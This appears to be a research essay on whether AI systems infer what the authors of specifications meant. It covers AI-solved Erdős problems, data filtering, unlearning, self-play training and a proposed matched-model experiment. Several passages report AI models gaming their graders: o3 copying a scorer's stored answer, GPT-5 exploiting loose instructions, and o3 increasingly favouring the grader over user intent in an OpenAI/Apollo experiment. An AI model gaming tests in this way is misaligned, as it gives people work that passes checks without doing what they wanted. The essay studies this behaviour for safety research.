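On Bloom's website, people do much of the work of interpreting a problem before an AI system attempts it. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. The original wording of Problem 728, about when one product of factorials divides another, allowed what Tao calls unwanted "trivial" solutions, so users of the website reconstructed what the problem was meant to ask. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle then solved it, with some feedback after a first attempt.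 *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own. Tao judged that the solution was in the spirit of the reconstructed problem.

A better proof checker doesn't remove the need to check that a formal statement matches the intended problem. For its benchmark of 68 difficult Erdős problems, Epoch AI uses a checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating. But it had AI write 18 of the formal statements and acknowledges that they may contain errors, which the checker couldn't detect.

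A proof can also be correct without being what anyone wanted. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini on Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open, and report resolving 13, four of them with apparently new solutions. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), Joseph Myers said that having AI systems formalise their own work could help separate 137 fundamentally flawed solutions from 63 technically correct ones. He thought it would help much less in deciding whether the correct ones proved anything interesting.

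A prover could itself question a statement if its designers gave it a way to, like the option to call for a person in the programming tasks. A very short proof of a problem open for decades is a warning sign, and a simple rule could make the prover report it without any model of the author. Suggesting the version that Erdős meant is harder, because it requires knowledge of his earlier paper or of what mathematicians find worth asking. Problem 124 is fairly encouraging for the use of a human-blind prover, since people spotted the mismatch within hours and the proof was still correct. People might take much longer to notice a mismatch in the formal specification of a large program.

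### Knowledge of intent and the disposition to act on it

A system knows what a writer meant if it contains that information and can use it under at least some conditions. Whether it does so when the specification rewards something else depends on its disposition. GPT-5 under loose instructions had much of the relevant knowledge but lacked the disposition to use it. The same was true of o3 when it copied the scorer's answer. By contrast, a solver that copies common sorting routines fills the gap in the specification correctly without knowing what anyone meant.

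Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that tests disposition more directly. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what users and developers prefer and what the grading algorithm rewards, then gave it cases where the two conflict. It strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. Having information about both did not determine which the model would follow, and training seems to have pushed it towards the grader.

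Reinforcement learning can produce this change without removing any knowledge. For example, if a test is wrong, only the exploit earns the reward. A researcher could check whether the knowledge remains by training a probe to detect when a test contradicts the description. If the probe worked equally well before and after reinforcement learning while the exploit rate rose, the change would be in disposition. Maia-2's hidden information about threats on the chessboard suggests this result is possible.

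This leaves Andreas's claim about inference largely intact but limits what follows from his claim about control. Information about what people want can affect a model's output without making the model give them what they want. That information can even help with an exploit, as when a model uses its knowledge of how people write scoring programs to find the stored answer. A system without that knowledge would be less likely to find such an elaborate exploit, but it could still find a simple one, such as returning an empty list.

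## Whether knowledge of authors can be left out or taken out

Developers who want a system to know less about the people who wrote its training data could remove clues about them from the data, leave some of the data out, try to erase the knowledge after training, or train without human examples. Most experiments on leaving data out or erasing knowledge concern dangerous knowledge, or a harmless stand-in for it such as medicine. They apply to models of authors only by analogy, because nearly every document has an author but only some are about medicine.

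### Removing names and comments

The mildest option is to delete a program's comments and replace its meaningful names with placeholders, which leaves working code but removes much of the evidence of its purpose. When Le and colleagues renamed everything in a set of Python programs, GPT-4o's summaries got worse, and the scores of three other models fell by between 11 and 20 points out of 100.

The researchers also gave all four models a program and an input and asked for the output. Names don't affect a program's output, but changing them usually made the models less accurate. The table gives the four models' average percentage of correct first answers on 37 of the more complicated Python programs and 96 solutions to programming-contest problems.

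| Names in the program | Python programs | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85 | 90 |
| Neutral placeholders, such as `var1` | 81 | 83 |
| Strings that look almost the same as one another | 76 | 76 |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83 | 81 |
| Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds | 81 | 87 |

Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names help models recall memorised results. To test this, they wrote new inputs for the programs and counted how often a model gave the output for the old input instead. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with the look-alike names and twice with the misleading ones.

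Memory is probably only part of the explanation. If the models relied mainly on what names mean, misleading names should have reduced accuracy the most, but look-alike names did. Both models and people find look-alike names hard to tell apart, so some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with purpose.

All four models were trained on code with ordinary names and saw the renamed programs only in the test. A model trained on renamed code from the start might predict behaviour better, because it would have to learn from structure, but it would probably still struggle to work out what an unfamiliar program was for. Le and colleagues didn't test the effect of removing comments.

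Stripping names and comments also removes more of the evidence of purpose than of skill. The game records Karvonen used contain neither, but his network could still distinguish strong players from weak ones. A programmer's choice of algorithm and handling of errors would likewise remain after renaming.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes whole documents or passages before pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving their knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark medical text in a collection of educational web pages, then trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed every marked document for some models and only the marked words for others.

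Removing words worked much better. The largest model trained this way was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had the same effect as dividing the computation by about 30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

Filtering can also work in a domain-restricted system. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares protein models trained with and without viral data. The filtered model's predictions for viral proteins scored 0.116 lower on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. After both models were trained further in the same way on a mixture of proteins, the filtered one was still 0.063 behind on viral proteins but not measurably behind on others.

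A developer could similarly remove programmers' profiles, discussions of code and comments that explain a purpose. But no classifier could mark the words that reveal skill, because the evidence is spread across the whole program. A model can also learn from even small remnants of what was removed. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned basic French from only occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

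Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much of a missing skill a model learns from the rest of its data. They trained chess networks only on games without a check, which is a threat to the king that the player must answer immediately. At the first check of a new game, these networks' top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for networks trained on all kinds of games.

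Leaving out examples of check still made networks worse at picking legal moves. Marosi and Antal found pairs of positions in which one of two moves was legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. Networks trained without checks gave the legal move the higher probability in both positions in 65–78% of pairs, compared with 93–97% for the others. Another network had replies to check in its training input but was never trained to predict them. It gave about half its probability to moves that left the king in check.

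For chess, a simple formula predicts what happens when a filter misses some of the examples:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0).

Here *f* is the fraction of examples that remain, and the odds compare legal replies with moves that leave the king in danger. The formula applies to networks that predict the rest of the game equally well. Suppose the odds are 50 to 1 with all the examples and 5 to 1 with none. A filter that misses a tenth of the examples gives odds of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5, or 9.5 to 1, almost twice the 5 to 1 from a perfect filter. The formula also worked for capital cities in a large language model, but was less accurate for several other skills.

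As the chess networks improved in general, the odds without any examples fell from about 13% of the full odds to about 1.4%. Filtering therefore had a larger effect in the better networks, which agrees with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering is more effective in larger models.

Filtering the training data may be a hard way to prevent a system from learning to model authors. Code rarely includes direct statements about the programmer's skill, so a model that learns to estimate skill probably does so almost entirely from data that a filter would leave in. A developer could instead choose data whose authors are more alike. If every chess player in the data had the same rating, estimating ratings wouldn't improve a network's predictions. Similarly, a developer could keep only programs of roughly equal quality, though a system trained on them would have fewer examples of what distinguishes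 good code from bad.

A model can still learn how to handle a subject that was filtered out of its training data. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the models whose data had been filtered for medical words applied this training to new questions better than unfiltered models did. They cite earlier studies of toxic text, which found that filtering made such training harder. If the medical result also held for knowledge of authors, a system that couldn't infer a programmer's purpose might still learn to recognise an unclear specification and ask about it.

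### How quickly filtered knowledge returns

Marosi and Antal also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters after removing 97% of the documents containing Rust, a programming language. When they asked it to write Rust functions, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. After further training on the full data, equal to 13% of the model's total training, 37% of its attempts compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

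To test whether the model was just learning quickly in general, the researchers trained chess networks on a false rule that paired each check with a fixed but wrong reply. This rule was as hard to learn from scratch as the true one. Networks that had learned chess without checks needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the false rule as the true one, so their general knowledge of chess had prepared them specifically for replying to checks.

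Medical knowledge filtered out of training data can return even faster. In *DETER* (2026), which tests models with up to about a billion parameters, the largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by contrast, models trained without documents related to biological threats resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 300 million tokens of further training. The results may differ because the researchers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about biological threats.

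Filtering only the pretraining data wouldn't prevent a system from later getting the information it needs to model authors, even if nobody attacked it. The information could come from people rating its answers during post-training, or users might give it files full of names and comments.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove something a model has already learned. One method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the model so that the right answers become less likely. Another scrambles the internal states the model uses for the subject to be removed.

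Marosi and Antal compared chess networks that had unlearned how to answer a check with networks that had never learned it. When both started from the same score and received the missing examples, the networks that had never learned needed 5 to 20 times as much data to reach the target. Networks that had unlearned by reversed training recovered even without those examples, again giving 81–91% of the relevant probability to legal replies within 12 steps of training on positions without checks. Networks that had never learned gained less than 3 percentage points.

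Unlearning had therefore suppressed the skill without removing much of what supported it. In models trained on ordinary web text, never having learned the skill gave a smaller advantage over unlearning it, partly because unlearning hadn't lowered the skill as far. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models were ten times as resistant to further training as models treated with a leading unlearning method. If unlearning only suppressed a model's knowledge of authors, that knowledge might recover during ordinary training on code, since nearly all human-written code contains evidence about its authors.

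Researchers have also tried disabling the parts of language models that seem to represent what people think. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of contrasting stories. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where Tom will look first. A comparison story is about an out-of-date printed bus timetable. Both involve outdated information, but only the first requires the model to represent a person's belief.

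The researchers identified the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story and switched off at most 1% of each model's units. The models then got worse at answering other questions about people's mental states and at understanding what speakers meant beyond their literal words, a skill close to charitable reading. Scores on tests of grammar and simple logical relations between sentences didn't clearly fall.

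If the same units support both abilities, removing a human model would make a system worse at filling gaps, as the first view predicts. But switching off the units that responded most to the stories lowered scores on questions about mental states by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical analysis, only 0.06 more than switching off the units that responded least. The units that responded most may not be specific to people, either. In the models the researchers checked, switching them off had a similar effect on tracking the state of objects, which a system also needs to do to follow the variables in a program.

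*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that altering only 0.001% of a model's parameters can substantially change its performance on questions about mental states. The same changes disrupt activity the model uses to reason about context in general. It may be impossible to remove a model of people this way without damaging abilities a technical system needs, though neither study tested programming.

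### Training without human examples

A developer could avoid most of this by using no human examples. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves. It used only the rules and the result of each game, so its data contained no human games from which it could learn about the players.

Doing the same for programming is harder because no single rule defines a good program. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model sets its own coding tasks and then solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of them from the others. A Python interpreter checks the answer. The model gets the highest reward for setting tasks that it can sometimes solve but usually can't. For example, if it solves a task in two of eight attempts, the reward for setting it is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. The reward is zero if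 it always or never solves the task.

This practice raised the average mathematics scores of two models by 10.9 and 15.2 points. The one that had received extra training on code began 3.6 points behind the other and finished 0.7 points ahead. But "zero data" means only that people supplied no tasks or answers for this stage. The models tested were versions of Qwen and Llama, which had already learned from a great deal of human writing. After training, they often wrote comments to plan their programs, a habit they may have acquired from human code. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a follow-up study, also starts from pretrained Qwen models.

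The method removes little of the human material that went into the system. The interpreter also accepts any answer that satisfies the task, so this practice does not reward the model for learning what an unclear request means.

Another approach is to generate training data by formal rules. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, first trained language models on sequences that simple programs had produced. Some sequences contained balanced brackets, and others showed a list before and after sorting or removing repeats. The models then trained on human text, code or mathematics. The first stage added as little as 0.1–0.3% to the training data, but models that went through it needed less human-written data to perform as well as models that skipped it. They needed 67% of the usual amount for code, 55% for ordinary language and 86% for mathematics.

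The models learned something useful about handling sequences from the generated data, but the data didn't replace human code. A developer who used this method would still need two thirds of the original code and would keep most of the evidence about its authors. Jin and Rinard's model shows that random programs can be enough training data for a very small programming language, but a system trained that way would lack the bias towards ordinary solutions that comes from training on human code.

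Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in virtual environments generated by a program. They think this is much less likely to produce models of humans than training on text or video made by people. Such environments contain no record of human behaviour, but somebody still has to write the program.

### What the tasks and the language reveal

People also choose the tasks and the notation. Python's built-in `sorted` function keeps repeated values because programmers often want to put everything in a list in order. A system that combines Python's functions at random will find a correct sort much sooner than one that must build it from comparisons and swaps. The first system benefits from what programmers wanted to do, even if it has never seen any of their programs.

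An environment can also reveal preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed that an algorithm could infer what someone wanted from how she had left a small simulated room. In one case, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest route. The robot can predict that it will break the vase, but its instructions don't tell it to avoid doing so. But the vase is still intact even though Alice has been using the room, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

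Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has walked past the vase 60 times. Each time, she has a 5% chance of breaking it if she doesn't care about it and a 0.1% chance if she does. The chance that the vase survives all 60 walks is then 5% if she doesn't care and 94% if she does. A robot that initially thought there was a 10% chance that she cared should raise that to 69% after seeing the vase intact.

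The algorithm makes this inference by considering everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived:

p(room | preferences) = Σ p(history | preferences), summed over all histories that end with the room as it is.

The robot looks for the preferences that make the present state of the room most likely, then combines them with its instructions. The two can conflict, for example when Alice wants a messy room cleaned.

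The inference works only if Alice had a chance to do otherwise. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Shah and Krasheninnikov describe a room where the vase is far from her usual route. It would probably have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its survival is weak evidence that she did. With the numbers above, two walks past the vase would raise the probability that she cares only from 10% to 11%. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the clearer example of a house of cards, which can't build itself, so somebody must have cared enough to make the effort.

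Similar reasoning could help with the sorting test that checks only order and not whether repeated scores are kept. If a club has kept a list with repeated scores for years, someone who disliked the repeats would probably have removed them. A system that knew this could infer that it should keep the repeats, even without a comment explaining what the list was for.

But a system can learn from an environment that contains information about a person without forming a model of that person. Shah and his colleagues designed their algorithm to assume that a person had arranged the room. They also supplied a model of how the room worked and a list of features that might matter. A network trained on generated programs gets none of this. If one person wrote the generator, that person's choices are the same throughout the data, so representing the person wouldn't improve the network's predictions.

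The argument from prediction becomes stronger when many people with different aims set the tasks. Even then, the information that leaks may mostly be about preferences people share, such as not wanting vases broken or data lost. That would count as a human model in the broad sense, but it would contain little about any particular author's skill or beliefs. Hubinger warns in his account of STEM AI that a very capable system might infer more. These leaks make it hard to remove all information about people, but they don't show that a system would have enough to manipulate anyone.

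### An experiment with matched models

None of these studies tests whether models trained with information about authors treat gaps in a specification differently from models trained without it. A researcher could test this by training small networks from scratch on different versions of the same programs. One network would train on the original programs, and another on copies with the comments removed, the names replaced by placeholders and the layout made uniform.

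The third network would be trained on programs whose comments and names had been swapped with those of other programs that do the same job, as far as their structures allow. A sorting routine would still have names and comments about sorting, but another programmer would have written them. Without this network, a researcher couldn't tell whether the second did worse because it lacked information about authors or about sorting.

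The programs would have to come from people with different skills and purposes. Contest entries come with skill ratings, but everyone who enters a contest has the same purpose, which is to pass its tests. So the collection would also need ordinary projects, including some that keep repeated values and some that remove them.

All three networks would then attempt the same tasks, before and after the same reinforcement learning. Some specifications would be complete and others would have deliberate gaps, such as a sorting test that checks only the order. Surrounding code could show what the result was for without using informative names, for example by calculating a median from it. The researcher would measure three things:

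- **Ability:** how often each network solves tasks with complete specifications.
- **Information about authors:** how well probes can predict an author's skill and purpose, compared with probes on an untrained network.
- **Exploitation:** how often a solution passes an incomplete test but fails a hidden test of what the writer meant, counting only tasks that the network can solve when the specification is complete.

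The three views predict different results for the networks trained on stripped or exchanged cues.

| View | Ability | Information about authors | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data brings author models, which fill gaps | May fall slightly | Falls, though some remains in the code | Rises, especially where the writer wants something unusual |
| Gaps need no author model | Stays similar if information about the subject remains | May fall | Stays similar where a common solution or general rule is enough |
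| A human-blind system is possible and worth building | Stays high enough to be useful | Falls too low to affect behaviour | May rise, but people notice more of the bad solutions |

The third network is the best test for distinguishing the first two views. If it exploits gaps more often than the first network but is equally capable, the link between a program and its author must have been helping. If only the second network gets worse, the cause is probably missing information about the subject.

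To test the third view, people would also have to review the solutions without knowing which network wrote them. An increase in exploitation might be acceptable if the reviewers could easily see the faults. If probes still found a lot of information about authors in the second network, stripping the data wouldn't have made that network human-blind, and the researcher would need to add one trained on generated programs.

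Small networks might be enough for a first attempt. Marosi and Antal used small models to predict how removing examples would delay skills in much larger ones. It is less certain that small models could predict exploitation, because a network must be able to find an exploit before anyone can measure whether the network uses it.
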